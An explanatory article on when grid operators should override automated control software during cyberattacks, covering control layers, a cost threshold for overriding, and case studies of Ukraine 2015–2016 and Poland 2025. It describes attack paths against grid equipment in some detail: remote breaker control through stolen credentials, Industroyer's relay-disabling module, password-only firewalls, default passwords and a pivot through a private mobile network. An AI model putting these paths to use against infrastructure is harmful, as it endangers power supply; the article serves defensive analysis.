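# Overriding automated grid-control software during cyberattacks: when people should take control and when software should act alone

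## How grid control is divided between software and people

A power grid stores very little electricity, so supply has to match demand from one second to the next, and software does most of the matching. People in control rooms supervise this software and can override it by stopping an automated function, blocking its commands, or replacing it with a person or a simpler controller. During a cyberattack, an intruder may send commands through the grid's own control systems or feed them false measurements. An override can stop the damage, but it can also cause an outage itself, because the fallback control (the human or automatic control that remains afterwards) is usually slower or cruder than the software it replaces.

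### What has to stay in balance

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the reliability standards for North America's four interconnected grids. Its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) compares each grid to a single large machine. The generators in a grid rotate in step, and their common speed is the grid's frequency, nominally 60 cycles per second (hertz, Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe. The frequency rises when plants feed in more power than customers draw, and falls when they feed in less. Small deviations happen all the time, and a grid loses a generator on most days, but a deep fall in frequency can damage equipment and set off cascading outages.

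Operators also have to keep the voltage at each substation within limits and the current on each line below what the line can safely carry. Those problems are local, but the whole interconnection shares one frequency, so a control error in one area affects the frequency in all the others.

### From milliseconds to hours

The sudden loss of a large power plant involves nearly every layer of grid control. If a short circuit causes the loss, a protection relay detects the fault and opens a circuit breaker to disconnect the faulty equipment, typically within tens of milliseconds. The relay follows settings that engineers chose long beforehand, and nobody approves the individual disconnection.

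Supply is now short and the frequency starts to fall. The spinning masses of the remaining generators release energy into the network, which slows the fall. This effect, called inertia, is physics more than control. Then the governors respond, working much like a car's cruise control. Each governor measures the frequency at its own plant and raises the plant's output when the frequency drops, without any outside signal. NERC puts governor action in the range of milliseconds to seconds, far faster than any operator. Solar farms, batteries and many wind turbines connect through inverters, power electronics with no spinning mass tied to the grid. Inverters can imitate inertia and governor action, with varying success.

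After one recorded loss of a large generator in the western United States, the frequency reached its lowest point in about ten seconds. If it had fallen much lower, under-frequency relays would have automatically disconnected blocks of customers to save the rest of the system. Governors stop the fall, but they do not bring the frequency back to 60 Hz.

That job belongs mainly to automatic generation control (AGC), software that adjusts power plants every few seconds to hold frequency and power exchanges at their targets. AGC takes its data from SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system through which a control room sees and commands distant equipment. At each substation a remote terminal unit (RTU) passes measurements to the control room and commands to the equipment. Most SCADA systems collect the measurements every two to six seconds. From them AGC computes how far its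 area is out of balance, a quantity called the area control error (ACE). Leaving out two small corrections, the formula is

$$\text{ACE} = (N_A - N_S) - 10K(F_A - F_S)$$

where $N_A$ and $N_S$ are the actual and scheduled net flows out of the area in megawatts, $F_A$ and $F_S$ are the actual and scheduled frequencies, and $K$ is the area's assigned share in supporting the frequency, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 Hz.

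In an example from NERC, an area with $K = -50$ has agreed to buy 300 MW, but 310 MW is flowing in and the frequency is 60.01 Hz. Inflows count as negative, so ACE is $(-310 + 300) + 5 = -5$ MW, and the area should generate 5 MW more. If the meters wrongly showed an inflow of 290 MW, the same formula would give +15 MW, and AGC would tend to lower output in an area that was already short of power, even though the software was working correctly. False data injection attacks exploit this dependence on measurements by falsifying them, so that software or people act on a wrong picture of the grid.

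Human operators act over minutes, calling up reserve plants, changing power exchanges with neighbouring grids, and opening or closing breakers through SCADA. Field crews handle work that must be done on the equipment itself, and they may take hours to arrive.

| Layer | Timescale | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Milliseconds to fractions of a second | Settings, in advance |
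| Governors and inverter controls | Milliseconds to about a minute | Settings, in advance |
| AGC | New signals every few seconds, full effect over 1–10 minutes | Targets, and whether AGC stays on |
| Operators using SCADA | Minutes to hours | Each action |
| Field crews | Hours | Each action, at the equipment |

Automatic generation control (AGC) has a human on the loop, meaning the software acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. With a human in the loop, software acts only after a person approves, as when a program proposes a switching action to an operator. Neither arrangement is practical for relays and governors during an event. If an attacker has altered a relay's settings, the operator learns of it after the breaker has opened. An override of the fastest layers therefore has to be automatic, or people have to carry it out beforehand as a precaution.

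### Where machine learning is in use

Relays, governors and AGC are conventional automation, which applies formulas and thresholds that engineers wrote down. Nothing described so far requires machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program derives its behaviour from data. Most of the automation that attackers have reached is also conventional, including the systems they attacked in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 and in Poland in 2025. The problem of overriding grid software is older than the use of AI in grids, and most of the evidence about it comes from conventional software.

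The more a machine-learning system can act on its own, the more it adds to the problem. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), a general framework for AI in operations, describes a system's autonomy partly by the range of actions open to it, its authority to commit to them, its speed and the arrangements for overriding it. Authority matters most in a control room. A poor demand forecast can mislead an operator, but it affects a power plant only if an operator or a conventional program acts on it.

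By that measure, most machine learning in grid operation in 2026 is advisory. ERCOT operates the grid for about 90% of Texas's electricity demand, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two learned forecasting tools in service in August 2025. One predicts how much charge the state's batteries will hold, and the other predicts the consumption of large flexible users. Both forecast from two hours to a week ahead and update hourly. ERCOT was also developing a tool to find the errors behind abnormal market prices. Most of these anomalies came from wrong inputs to the program that dispatches power plants, and the existing rule-based check could miss some problems for more than six months.

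The same document describes real-time decision support only as a possibility. A language model might read SCADA data and recommend an action, such as disconnecting some customers in an emergency, but it would not carry out the action itself. ERCOT attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what learned models do, and adds that data may need stronger protection once critical operating decisions depend on them. Such dependence blurs the line between advising and acting, because a forecast that feeds an automatic scheduler can move equipment without anyone having reviewed the forecast.

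Reports from elsewhere describe a pattern similar to the one in Texas. The ISON (2024) brief, from a network of system operators in several countries, reports that AI is used mainly in research on decision support. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that US utilities use it to forecast demand and rank maintenance work, but that outputs nobody can audit limit wider use. A legal overview on Mondaq (2026) lists market bidding, plant operations and wildfire detection as uses for companies that own power plants. National laboratories are testing more ambitious tools. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes trials in a laboratory control centre of tools that would help operators during storms and attacks, with people keeping oversight. Much of the federally funded work described in POWER's *AI Is Usually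 Cast as a Grid Burden* is for planning, such as cutting the time needed for studies on connecting new data centres from months to minutes.

Machine-learning software does act on its own in some places, mostly at the edges of the grid. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that operators have begun to use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, and describes systems that adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings without human approval. In RAND's model of one very cold week in Europe, these building systems more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. Thousands of buildings controlled by the same software would have a considerable effect on the grid, even though each building has little effect alone.

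Machine learning is still mostly a future possibility for controllers closer to the equipment. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) said that machine learning in local controllers would make instant on-site decisions feasible. The National Laboratory of the Rockies lists autonomous response to cyberattacks among its research aims in *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*.

This inventory probably has gaps. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Connecticut's attorney general told the state's regulator in October 2026 that the extent of AI use by utilities there is not public. In September, New York's regulator had ordered its utilities to report on their AI twice a year. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service as uses, none of which is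 direct control.

Research from RAND suggests that AI can disrupt the work of the people who would have to take over, even when it only gives advice. In thousands of simulations of a grid, the performance of the whole grid began to decline as more operators used AI. Operators with AI chose from a wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to interpret and respond to the unexpected ones. The result is weak evidence about real control rooms because it comes from a model in a working paper, but it gives a reason to doubt that people will remain equally able to take over as the software around them changes.

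### Four kinds of override

An operator can *suspend a function*, such as AGC, and leave everything else running. Governors still respond to sudden frequency changes, but no software restores the frequency, so dispatchers have to set plant output themselves. This is manual control, in which a person decides each switching or output change. It is only as reliable as the measurements on the screen, so if SCADA shows false values, a dispatcher will make the same errors as AGC, but more slowly.

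Crews can *take local control*, which means running equipment from its own panel without the remote network. Network commands, genuine or forged, then have no effect, so a compromised control room can no longer operate the equipment remotely. Taking local control is slow because someone has to reach each site. While a site is under local control, the control room can operate it only by talking to the people there. The method requires enough trained staff, working radios or telephones, and equipment that the attacker has not damaged.

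A utility can *isolate the network*. Operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, is usually connected to some office systems, equipment vendors and neighbouring utilities, and isolation cuts those connections. (Islanding is different. It is the electrical separation of part of a grid.) Automation inside the OT network keeps running, so the immediate disruption can be small, though operators may lose forecasts, schedules and outside technical help. Isolation shuts out a remote intruder but does not remove malicious software that is already inside and needs no further instructions.

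The remaining option is to *switch to a simpler controller*, for example from a program that optimises many plants at once to one that follows a few fixed rules. The switch can happen automatically within seconds, which helps when people are too slow, but the grid loses some efficiency or precision. The switch achieves very little if both controllers read the same falsified sensor or run on the same compromised computer.

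### Two errors and a threshold

An operator who receives an alarm may wrongly leave compromised software in charge or wrongly disconnect sound software. Precautions against one mistake make the other more likely, so a rule such as "when in doubt, disconnect" is no better justified than the opposite rule until someone has roughly estimated the losses from each mistake.

Let $p$ be the probability that the software is compromised, given the alarm. Let $C$ be the cost of a needless override, such as an avoidable outage or hours of inefficient operation. Let $B$ be the loss that a justified override avoids, after subtracting what the override itself costs. Overriding then brings an expected gain of $pB$ and an expected cost of $(1-p)C$. It is the better choice when

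$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+B}.$$

If the avoidable loss $B$ equals the cost $C$ of a needless override, the threshold is one half. The larger $B$ is relative to $C$, the less certain the operator has to be before overriding.

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that the chance of compromise in any given hour is 1 in 10,000, and that the detector raises an alarm in 95% of hours with a compromise and 1% of hours without one. A million hours would then include 100 with a compromise, producing 95 alarms, and 999,900 without, producing 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are genuine, so $p$ is about 0.9%.

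Overriding is right when $B$ is more than about 105 times $C$. If $B$ is 200 times $C$, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%, and overriding is right. If the ratio is only 50, the threshold rises to 1/51, or about 2%, and overriding is wrong. Even when overriding is right, operators will find that the software was sound in roughly 99 of every 100 alarms, and an alarm will come about every four days. It is hard to imagine a control room keeping that up for long.

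Better evidence can change the decision. If a second detector with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first one's, $p$ rises from 0.9% to about 47%, well above both thresholds. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because two detectors that read the same measurements can be wrong together. A second check also takes time.

$C$ also depends on the kind of override. When $B$ is 50 times $C$, the alarm does not justify overriding in the case above. But if a milder step, perhaps isolating a network that runs well without outside connections, avoided the same loss with a tenth of the $C$, its threshold would be about 0.2% and the alarm would justify it. This favours taking reversible steps with a small $C$ on weak evidence, and steps with a large $C$, such as sending crews to every substation, only on strong evidence.

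The inputs are all hard to estimate. The hourly chance of compromise is probably the hardest, because few attacks on grids have been publicly documented. An attacker who can deliberately trigger false alarms also makes the calculation unreliable, because the attacker then partly controls the false-alarm rate.

The rule also assumes that there is time to act and that the fallback is sound. The available time depends on the attack and the grid, and simulations can estimate it. The formula can account for both conditions with $q$, the probability that the override comes soon enough and leaves a usable fallback. The expected gain shrinks to $pqB$, and the threshold rises to $C/(C+qB)$, even if a failed override does no further harm. With $B$ at 200 times $C$ and $q$ at one half, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.99%. The alarm in the example gives a probability of 0.94%, just below this threshold,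 so overriding would be a mistake, although it was clearly right with a dependable fallback.

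## Ukraine, 2015 and 2016: power restored by hand, and an attack that anticipated it

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine. It was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a power cut. The operators did not regain control of their software in time to prevent the outage. Their fallback was to send crews to close circuit breakers by hand, which restored power to everyone within about six hours.

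The fullest early account is E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). E-ISAC, the North American power industry's centre for sharing information about threats, wrote it with Michael Assante, Robert Lee and Tim Conway of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. The same three men wrote much of the later public analysis, so agreement between the accounts is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

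### Attackers at the operators' screens

The intruders entered the companies' office networks in the spring of 2015 through emails with infected attachments. Over more than six months they stole passwords, moved into the connected OT networks, and learned how each company's distribution software worked. By December they could use the same control screens as the dispatchers. E-ISAC suggests that the companies were attractive targets because their control rooms could open breakers remotely at many substations.

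According to Whitehead, Owens and colleagues (2017), in *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage*, the attackers opened the first breaker at 3:30 p.m., moved on to a second company a minute later and reached a third at about 4:00. Dispatchers could see the attackers using the cursors on their screens to open one breaker after another, but could not stop them. The cursors moved as if a person were guiding them, and Whitehead and colleagues found no sign of automation. The attack ran through at least 17 local dispatch centres, so it probably took a team.

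The SCADA software carried out commands from an operator's screen, as designed. Lee and Conway, in *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack*, call remote breaker control a feature, not a vulnerability. In their view, the weakness was that an intruder had access to it and the operators could neither detect nor prevent the takeover. Malware helped the attackers get in and later slowed the repair, but it did not cause the outage.

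At 4:10 p.m. the operators at one company disabled an administrator account that the attackers were using, but the attackers continued with another. The operators then shut down the whole SCADA system and finally the remote connection. One company cut remote access during the attack, but only in time to save one substation. The attack lasted about an hour.

A cursor that opens breakers by itself is close to proof that something is wrong, so the dispatchers hardly needed a detector. They lacked time and a prepared response. Disabling one account was the mildest override available, and it failed because the attackers had another. Shutting down SCADA would have been far more drastic but might have done little harm. In SANS Institute's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, written two weeks after the attack, Assante recalls many cases in which a utility lost SCADA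 for a while and no customer lost power. A distribution network keeps supplying power until something changes its state, such as a command to open a breaker. Losing SCADA adds risk, since nobody can see or correct a new problem from the control room, but a shutdown in the first few minutes would probably have saved more substations than it endangered.

E-ISAC therefore advised utilities to rehearse cutting remote access and to prepare to block remote commands across whole sections of a network, leaving only manual control. It also suggested limiting each workstation to one part of the grid and asking operators to confirm commands. The area limit would have contained the damage from any one workstation. Confirmation seems less useful against an attacker who already controls the operator's workstation, and E-ISAC expected attackers to respond to these controls by sending commands directly to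 the equipment.

### Damage to the means of recovery

The attackers also made recovery harder by corrupting the built-in software of communication devices that link the control room's network to substation equipment. E-ISAC calls this "blowing the bridges" because even if the operators had recovered their workstations, their commands would not have reached the breakers. The manufacturer could not repair the devices. The attackers also wiped workstations, servers and a module inside at least one RTU.

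The attackers had scheduled backup power supplies in advance to switch off that afternoon. One fed the servers at Kyivoblenergo, the company serving the region around Kyiv, and another fed the telephone exchange at a company in western Ukraine. Thousands of automated calls also flooded call centres, probably to frustrate customers, E-ISAC thinks. Kyivoblenergo later said that the calls slowed its response, because without SCADA it needed customers to report where the power was out.

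### How large the outage was

The usual figure of 225,000 customers comes from the US Department of Homeland Security, whose team interviewed staff at the affected companies. Kyivoblenergo's early figure of 80,000 covered only its own customers. SC Media's *First major blackout caused by hackers likely due to malware, says SANS* gave a figure of 700,000 in the first weeks after the attack, which later investigations did not support.

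The substation counts are less consistent. E-ISAC reports that at least 27 were lost across all three companies and considers that number low. It must be too low, because E-ISAC also reports in the same document that Kyivoblenergo alone lost 30, seven at 110 kilovolts and 23 at 35 kilovolts. Whitehead and colleagues put the number at more than 50, as do Lee and Conway. Part of the gap may come from counting different things, since operators could lose remote control of a substation that still had power.

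Kyivoblenergo had reconnected everyone by 6:56 p.m., about three and a half hours after the first breaker opened. Across the companies, SANS Institute gives a range of three to six hours, while lecture notes from LMU (2026) give one to six. The attack cut off a little over 130 MW of demand. E-ISAC rates the event as minor for Ukraine's power system as a whole but serious for the companies involved. Crews could restore power quickly in good part because the outage was small.

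### From automatic to manual mode

Operators first took SCADA offline, which stopped further commands but did not close the breakers that were already open. Whitehead and colleagues conclude that manual mode was then the only way to restore power. The companies sent crews to the substations by road. In an interview quoted by E&E News, a US homeland security official credited the people who "got in trucks and knew where to go".

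At each substation, the crew first switched the equipment from automatic to manual mode, which put it under local control. This order made sense because, while a substation still accepts remote commands, an attacker who still has access can reopen a breaker moments after a crew closes it. The crew then found the breakers that the attackers had opened and closed them by hand. Ukrainian substations still had manual controls from the Soviet period, so the crews did not need the ruined communication devices or any workstation. Staff stayed where they were needed because the control room could no longer operate the equipment.

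Closing the breakers restored power immediately because the attack had disconnected local networks from a national grid that was still running. UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024) contrasts such local blackouts with a collapse of the bulk system, which could leave a whole country without power for several days. After a collapse, closing a breaker would only connect one dead line to another. Operators would have to restart power plants and rebuild the grid piece by piece while keeping supply and demand in balance. The 2015 crews did not have to do this, so their success is weak evidence about whether people could restore a collapsed grid by hand.

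### Months without SCADA

Two months after the attack, the three companies were still running their networks under constraints. A decade later, Lee and Conway estimated that the loss of automation lasted almost a year.

During that time, someone had to be at the substation to open or close a breaker, and an ordinary fault, such as a tree on a line, would take longer to find and isolate. Keeping one person at each of 50 hypothetical substations around the clock would take 150 eight-hour shifts a day, for work that a few dispatchers used to do from one room. The Ukrainian companies staffed only the substations where they had to, so their burden was probably smaller.

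Deciding when to end manual control is also hard. Assante asked in 2016 how a utility could know that no other malware remained hidden in its equipment, and what it should do if it no longer trusted its own substations. Reconnecting too early could hand control back to the attacker. The burden of a long override therefore depends heavily on how fast a utility can inspect, clean and replace its control equipment, which is why E-ISAC recommended holding spare devices and clean copies of software. In Ukraine, not all of this burden came from the decision to override, because the attackers had destroyed devices needed for remote control and the companies would have had to work by hand for some time anyway.

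### Kyiv, 17 December 2016

Almost a year later, attackers struck Ukrenergo, the company that runs Ukraine's transmission grid. According to Wired's account, excerpted in Super Punch's *New Clues Show How Russia’s Grid Hackers Aimed for Physical Destruction* (2019), they opened every circuit breaker in a transmission station north of Kyiv just before midnight. Operators restored power about an hour later. Notes on the malware from LMU (2026) identify the station as Pivnichna and put the lost demand at about 200 MW, a fifth of the city's consumption. The attack cut more power than the 2015 one through a single substation, because a transmission station supplies many smaller ones.

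The 2016 attack almost certainly used software to do what people had done in 2015. In June 2017, the security companies ESET and Dragos published analyses of the malware, which ESET called Industroyer and Dragos called CrashOverride. It could send commands to breakers by itself. Salazar, Castro and colleagues, in *A Tale of Two Industroyers*, ran it in a sandbox, a software imitation of a control room and substations in which the malware behaved as if it were inside a real grid. They confirmed that it needed no human involvement once in place. Lee and Conway estimate that 20 people needed 45 minutes in 2015 to do what the malware could do in 45 seconds.

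Those times change which overrides are feasible. The 2015 attack lasted about an hour, which gave one company time to save a substation by cutting remote access. Nobody can notice an attack, work out what it is and choose a response in 45 seconds, so an effective override would have to be automatic or already in place. Isolation might not have helped either. E-ISAC's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) points out that the malware could map its surroundings and act on a timer without contact with its makers.

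The link between this malware and the outage was uncertain at first. ESET thought it highly probable and Dragos considered it confirmed, but by August 2017 Ukrenergo had not said it had found the malware on its systems. E-ISAC rated the analysis of the code at five out of five for credibility, but rated the malware's role in the blackout at only three, "possibly true". Lee, who heads Dragos, withdrew from that scoring. There was good circumstantial evidence for the link, since the code contained two activation dates, 17 and 20 December 2016, and its effects matched what had happened at the substation. Neowin's *New study hints at the potential motives behind the 2016 blackout* reports that Dragos later worked from Ukrenergo's network logs as well as the code, which makes the evidence for the link considerably stronger.

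### The attempt on the protection relays

The 2016 blackout lasted an hour, which seemed a small result for such elaborate software. Joe Slowik, an analyst at Dragos, later argued that the blackout was only the first stage of an attack on the substation's protection relays. Analysts had at first taken the attack for a repeat of 2015 with better tools.

Three parts of the malware matter to his argument. One opened breakers. Another wiped files that operators needed for recovery, after a built-in delay of one to two hours. A third targeted a particular family of protection relays. According to MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attack methods, this part puts a relay into a maintenance state, so the relay stops protecting the line until someone goes to it and resets it.

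Disabling a relay does no harm while the substation is dead, because no current is flowing. But if the line short-circuited after power returned, the disabled relay would not open a breaker, and a very large current could keep flowing until other protection reacted or the equipment failed. Re-energizing also brings surges and unusual flows, and faults are more likely then than in steady operation.

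Slowik believes the attackers expected Ukrenergo's staff to respond much as the distribution companies had a year before. With their screens wiped and a large part of Kyiv without power, the staff would hurry to close the breakers by hand. The manual restoration that had worked the year before would then have caused the damage, by returning power to equipment that had lost its protection.

The evidence becomes weaker at each step from the code to the plan:

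| Claim | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The malware could open breakers without a human operator | Code, and tests in a sandbox | Strong |
| It included tools to wipe files and disable relays | Code | Strong |
| It caused the blackout of 17 December | Matching dates and effects, later network logs | Probable |
| The attackers tried to disable relays in that attack | Dragos's analysis of code and logs | Probable |
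| They wanted staff to re-energize unprotected equipment | The order of the stages, and the use of a relay tool at all | Plausible inference |
| Success would have meant weeks or months of outage | A projection from the inferred plan | Speculative |

There are other explanations for the relay tool. The malware had functions the attackers did not use that night, and E-ISAC considered the event a possible test or demonstration of capability. The attackers may also have wanted to prolong the blackout, since careful operators would have to reset each disabled relay before restoring power. Still, disabling relays matters mostly during restoration, which is a good reason to take Slowik's explanation seriously. Even if he is right about the plan, physical damage was not certain. A fault or overload would have had to occur while the relays were disabled, and any backup protection would have had to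 fail or act too slowly.

The relay attack did not work. Dragos writes that it "as implemented failed", which suggests that the attackers made a mistake rather than that a precaution stopped them. Sandbox tests suggest similar carelessness elsewhere in the malware, which had several bugs and worked on only some types of substation equipment. In 2017 E-ISAC also noted that the published analyses did not establish whether the substation had relays of the targeted type, or whether the malware could reach them. Neither explanation offers much reassurance about future attacks. UC Santa Cruz reports that a second version of Industroyer, used against Ukraine in 2022, no longer had the earlier bugs.

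### What restoring a grid by hand requires

The relay attack shows that manual control can still depend on software. When a crew closes a breaker from a local panel, they rely on a relay to open it again if something goes wrong, because no person can react within milliseconds. Modern relays are small computers, and an attacker may have tampered with them before the crew takes over. The popular lesson of 2015, that a grid can survive a cyberattack if people can still run it by hand, is therefore incomplete.

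A crew can deal with this by testing the relays before closing the breakers, but every test prolongs the outage. In 2015, when there was no sign of an attack on protection, speed was a reasonable priority. After 2016, a crew has to ask what else the attacker might have changed. Lee and Conway argue that a utility might sensibly disconnect a line itself if it detects tampering, as some utilities cut power when wildfire risk is high. As with any override, even a small chance of tampering can justify disconnecting the line if doing so would avoid enough damage.

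Restoring power by hand also requires people who know how to do it. Lee and Conway attribute Ukraine's quick recovery largely to operators who still knew how to run their networks manually and had practice with storms and broken equipment. A few months before the attack, Assante and two colleagues had described the decline of such staff in the United States. E&E News retells their story of "Fred", who slept at his substation and would change a setting when someone phoned to ask. Assante and his colleagues proposed hiring a few people like Fred for the most important parts of the grid, or installing simple controls with no outside connection to do the same job.

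The distance between substations and the number of them matter as much as the crews' skill. Marty Edwards, who then led the US government's response team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier for a utility with its staff in one small region than for one spread over several states. Suppose a company has ten crews and each needs an hour per substation, including the drive. They could cover 50 substations in five hours, roughly what Ukraine managed, but 500 would take them 50 hours, and the batteries that run a substation's own equipment may not last that long. Travel can also be dangerous. Industrial Cyber's *Russia-backed Sandworm hackers disrupt Ukraine power grid using novel OT attack techniques* describes an outage that attackers caused in Ukraine in late 2022 during mass missile strikes, when sending crews out would have put lives at risk.

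These limits explain why Assante, when he praised the Ukrainian crews in the SANS Institute post in January 2016, warned that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems in the same way. Automation tends to remove the staff, the practice and sometimes the hand-operated switches, because a company that can operate a substation remotely has little reason to pay for them. It also gives attackers more places to attack, so the companies that most need a manual fallback may have kept the least of it.

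People in the industry disagreed about whether to bring back the old controls. Cris Thomas of Tenable, a security company, told E&E News that neglecting cyberdefence in favour of manual operation was "a step backward", and recommended better patching and more secure software. Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents large US utilities, replied in effect that no protection works every time and that utilities should plan to run in a degraded state. A bill then before Congress proposed research into non-digital backups.

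The disagreement is partly about how much patching can achieve. Lee and Conway report that Dragos found 64% of patches for industrial control systems did not remove the risk, because the components were insecure by design. Dragos sells monitoring for such systems and has an interest in that conclusion, but the 2015 attack supports it to some extent. The attackers opened the breakers using the companies' own software, which was working normally, so a patch to that software would have changed little. Patching and manual backups protect against different failures, so a utility that can afford both does not have to choose between them.

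Ten years on, Lee and Conway say that people often mistake the six-hour restoration for a defensive success. The crews knew what to do when equipment failed, but the companies had no plan for an intruder operating it. Lee and Conway now recommend having staff who can recognise suspicious behaviour at a particular substation while an attack is still developing, and who have the authority to stop planned maintenance and put the grid into a cautious operating mode until someone has checked the equipment. This is far less of a burden than months of manual control, but it requires a utility to monitor its own control network, which the Ukrainian companies could not do in 2015.

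## Poland, 2025: lost remote control and a backup link used by the attacker

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers damaged control equipment at wind and solar farms across Poland and stopped a steam turbine at a heating plant. They also tried to wipe the computers of a second, much larger heating plant. No customer lost electricity or heat. In Ukraine, attackers had opened breakers and then destroyed communication devices to slow the repair. The attackers at the Polish farms destroyed devices without opening breakers first, so the distribution companies lost remote control of sites that were still generating normally.

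### Farms that kept generating

The main account of the farms is the *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team. The report counts at least 30 farms. Each farm feeds the grid through its own usually unstaffed substation, which the local distribution company monitors and controls through an RTU.

At every affected substation, the firewall, which filters traffic between networks, also let engineers connect remotely. Its login page was open to the internet and required only a password. Companies in this industry often use the same accounts at many sites, so a single stolen password may have given the attacker access to several farms. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* gives other reasons why small generators are exposed. Their owners build them on tight budgets and depend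 on remote access, and many sites are too small to be covered by the security rules for large plants.

The attackers disabled the RTUs by corrupting their built-in software or deleting their files. At some sites they also wiped the local computer that shows the substation's state, and they made communication devices unreachable. They did at least part of this with software that went through each network segment in order and stopped at the first device it could not disable, so one well-configured device could by luck protect the ones after it.

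In two cases the attackers deleted files that protection relays needed, and the relays shut down and could not restart. An earlier attempt to disable relays, in Kyiv in 2016, had failed.

The farms went on generating because an RTU only carries information and commands. Controllers inside each turbine or inverter run the equipment using local measurements, and they presumably kept their last settings when no new commands arrived. If engineers had instead set the farms to shut down on losing contact with the grid operator, the attackers would have switched off 30 power plants by breaking their RTUs, without having to learn how the plants worked. Continuing to generate was the better default because the farms themselves were sound and demand is high in cold weather.

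CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation as well, but it reports analyses showing that the Polish grid would have stayed stable at the time even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. Politicians described a greater danger. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes a senior minister as saying the attack came "very close" to causing a blackout, and the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* claims that 500,000 people could have lost electricity.

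CERT Polska's finding deserves more weight because it is based on an analysis of the capacity at risk. The British figure also closely resembles the number of customers who receive heat, not electricity, from the larger heating plant. However, CERT Polska's finding covers only these farms in that period, and Dragos warns that similar access to more sites at once could have physical effects.

CERT Polska and the British and EU governments blame the attacks on a unit of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. ESET and Dragos instead attribute them with moderate confidence to Sandworm, a different Russian state group, according to The Hacker News' *CERT Polska Details Coordinated Cyber Attacks on 30+ Wind and Solar Farms* (2026).

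### If the operator had needed less power

Continuing to generate is a safe default only while the grid can use the power. If the operator had needed to reduce the farms' output that day, it could not have done so through the damaged RTUs. The consequences would have depended on why it needed the reduction.

A surplus across the whole country would probably have been manageable, because any other plant with room to reduce its output could have compensated. For example, if the 30 farms had each produced a hypothetical 20 MW, the operator could have offset all of it by reducing output elsewhere by 600 MW. That would have cost money, but nobody would have had to visit a farm.

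An overloaded line is harder to deal with, because only generators in the right place can relieve it. Suppose three farms producing 40 MW each feed a line that can safely carry only 100 MW after a neighbouring line has failed, so the operator has to remove 20 MW. With working RTUs, it could instruct each farm to produce about 7 MW less and see the result within minutes. Without them, it could telephone the owners, whose own remote access probably ran through the same damaged equipment, or send crews through the snow to unstaffed substations. If it still controlled a breaker at its end of one farm's connection, it could open that breaker, but this would remove 40 MW, twice as much as needed. If the operator took too long, a relay might disconnect the overloaded line, and the grid would lose all 120 MW.

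Losing remote control was therefore a small problem on 29 December, but it could be serious on a windy night with low demand and a line out of service. Attackers may be able to choose when to strike. In Poland, they had been preparing computers at some of the farms since at least 8 December, three weeks before the attack.

### Software that blocked the attack by itself

The larger heating plant supplies almost half a million customers. It is a combined heat and power plant, which generates electricity and uses the remaining heat to warm homes. CERT Polska found traces of intruders in the plant's network from March 2025. On 29 December, attackers tried to run a wiper, malware that destroys files, on computers throughout the organisation. Security software on those computers detected and blocked the attempt.

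This was the clearest success of the day, and software achieved it, apparently without waiting for anyone's approval. Letting it act alone was reasonable because a false alarm does little harm. If the software blocks a legitimate program on a workstation, someone loses an hour or an afternoon, while a wiper can destroy every computer in the organisation. In the threshold rule, $C$ is small and $B$ is large, so weak evidence is enough to justify blocking a program.

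The software that blocked the wiper did not keep intruders out. It had detected a probable attempt to steal passwords months earlier, and in July someone copied the organisation's entire database of user accounts. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group was responsible for the earlier and later activity.

### From a wind farm to a heating plant

Investigators took more than three months to reconstruct the attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, traces the attack to one of the wind farms.

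A private mobile network, or private APN, connected the two sites. It uses ordinary mobile phone infrastructure, but only devices with the right SIM cards can join. The distribution company manages the network, and substations commonly use it as a backup link to the company's control room. Some use it as their main link.

Polish distribution companies already guard against a compromised farm by requiring all traffic between their own systems and the farm's RTU to pass through a serial connection, a simple cable link that gives an intruder few ways to reach the control room. The wind farm met this requirement with a serial connection between its mobile router and the RTU. But the router also had an ordinary network connection that engineers could use to change its settings, and no rule covered it. This connection led into the part of the farm's network that the attackers already controlled.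 They used it to take over the router, then entered the private mobile network through the router.

Once the attackers were in, the network's configuration let them contact any other device on it, even though the sites had little reason to communicate with each other. From 18 December they searched the network and found a small controller with a built-in modem at the heating plant. The controller exchanged data with the distribution company, and its factory-set password still worked. It was also connected to the plant's SCADA system and to the equipment that ran the plant's main processes.

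The serial requirement may well have protected the control room, but it did not protect the sites from each other. The attackers tried to log in to the plant's main firewall from inside the plant's network and failed, then failed again three days later. By then they hardly needed access to it, because they had already bypassed it through the backup link. As far as CERT Polska knows, this was the first real attack seen to use a private mobile network in this way.

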